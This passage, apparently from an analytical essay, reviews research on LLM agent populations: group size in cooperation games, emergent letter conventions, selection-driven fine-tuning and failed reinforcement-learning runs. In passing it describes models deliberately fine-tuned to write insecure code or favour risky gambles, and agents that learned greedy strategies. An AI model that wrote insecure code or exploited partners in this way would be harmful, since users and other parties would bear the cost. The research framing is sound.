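|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups settled in selfish, low-welfare states in all three games, partly because contributors in larger groups get back less of their own money. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of 4 and about 3% of it in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup. If half the users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, and its members do well enough for others to copy them. A random group of 64 is almost never entirely collective.

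An average of 4% could mean that all 100 runs were near 4%, or that 96 were at 0% and four were at 100%. The second case would give a standard error of about 2 points, but the published one rounds to zero. If the published standard errors measure variation over the 100 runs, as seems likely, then the runs with large groups seem to have ended in much the same state.

In small groups playing the common resource game, welfare varied little between runs, with a standard deviation below 5 points. The share of selfish Gemini users varied much more, averaging 41% of the population with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so runs with similar welfare could have very different mixtures of users. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, this group's average share rose to 87% and its standard deviation fell below 5 points. This fits the theory that chance affects the outcome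 only when selection is weak. The mixtures may not have been permanent, because a drifting population could pass through many of them if the simulation continued.

The same result is a reason not to treat the attitude in a prompt as a value. With stronger selection, only 12% of users were collective, yet welfare reached 94%, because the strategies Gemini wrote when told to be selfish still preserved the resource in small groups. The simulation offers users only six combinations, so no others could emerge in any run.

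### Which convention wins

Conventions are useful for testing the effect of chance, because several options work equally well if everyone picks the same one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 agents at random and had each agent name one of ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

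Over 20 to 40 runs per model, different letters won, but some won much more often than others, partly because individual agents already favoured certain letters. A preference could also appear in a population whose members had none at first. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third turn this had risen to 56.3%, because they reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time.

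A slight lean like this matters more in a larger group. If 24 agents each choose M with a probability of 56.3%, there is about a one in five chance that fewer than half will choose it. With 1,000 agents, the chance is about 0.003%. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded the probabilities of models' responses to every possible memory and used them to simulate populations of many sizes. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the groups grew. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

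Re-running a large population of one model therefore gives the same convention, but changing the model may give a different one. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies.

The starting state can still matter. Ashery and colleagues took populations that already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. Everyone switched once there were enough of these agents, which took from 2% to 67% of the population. So most of these conventions were alternative stable states, though some were much easier to leave than others. Llama 3.1 populations, however, abandoned their weaker letter even without the added agents.

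The ordinary agents used the letter only to get points. The committed newcomers behaved as if one letter mattered for its own sake, but only because the experimenters had programmed them to.

Populations of language models may also be more uniform than groups of people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that the agents' outcomes in a cooperation game tended to vary less than those of human participants. Close agreement between runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that separate human groups would agree as closely.

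### Training on selected answers

In these populations, prompts and memories change while the model's weights stay the same. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week independent project from 2026, changed the weights. It used two small models, fine-tuned either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to a prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. New prompts were then used to measure how much the trait had changed. For insecure code, these were questions about the model's own coding habits.

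The forecast borrows from animal breeding, where the change in a herd depends on how much the animals vary and which ones the breeder keeps. Here, spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. The expected difference between the kept answers and the whole pool is

spread × agreement

If three of the six answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.5. With an agreement of 0.4, the share of answers that choose the gamble should be 0.2 higher among the kept answers than in the pool, and training should raise the model's rate of gambling from about 0.5 to about 0.7. If all six answers choose the gamble, the spread is zero and no judge can change that rate by selecting among them.

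Across 367 rounds, this product accounted for 80% of the variation in the difference between kept answers and the pool. Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The project also simulated runs with random noise added at each step. The simulated endpoints had a standard deviation of 0.387, close to the observed 0.370. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the observed endpoints contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide.

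One run stalled because its answers had become too similar. Adding answers from the original model, before its fine-tuning, restored the variety, and the judge could shift the trait again. In another run, a judge that always chose the less risky answer reversed a trend towards gambling. Each result comes from a single experiment.

In one set of runs that differed only in the seed, the trait increased in some runs and decreased in others. The project traced this to changes during training in how the judge's preferences correlated with the trait. That correlation can differ between pools of answers, and each round of training changes the next pool. If the correlation starts near zero, a small chance difference may determine whether it becomes positive or negative. This is the kind of feedback the sceptic had in mind, and it affected something closer to a value than a convention about letters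 is. But the evidence comes from short runs of two small models, and the project measured only the models' answers about what they would choose and their descriptions of their own coding.

### Runs that fail

Runs with different seeds can also appear to give different results because training broke down in some of them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of agents to divide ten coins. In each round, each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, and neither knows at first which it is. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins. If the coins always go to the agent who values them more, each agent averages 50 points a round over time. If both always claim all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

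Models from several families learned to play greedily under ordinary reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues then used a method that encourages an agent to help its partner when play has been going well and to retaliate when it has not. Across eight seeds, the agents averaged 41.6 points against copies of themselves, with a standard deviation of 8.5, but hardly any run scored near that average. Two seeds ended at about the greedy score, so the other six must have averaged about 46.

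A technical fault may explain why training appeared to produce two selfish agents alongside six cooperative ones. In the poor runs, the probabilities that the model gave its own outputs eventually stopped matching those the training program used. Updates went wrong, the agents' language deteriorated and they often failed to follow the required format. The program then had to ask again, which left time for fewer updates. But the mismatch developed late, so the greedy play may have come first, and the published account does not show which caused which.

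Training runs can also appear to agree because they have all broken down. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs, each with a different seed, began to produce malformed text after about 400 steps. A table of their low scores might suggest convergence, but anyone who read the transcripts would see that the runs had broken down.

An experimenter can guard against both mistakes by counting malformed answers and testing each run on unrelated tasks. If a greedy agent still writes clear offers and wins more from generous partners than a cooperative agent does, it has learned a greedy strategy. To find out whether it also values having more than its partner, she could fix the agent's own share of the coins and let it choose only its partner's share.
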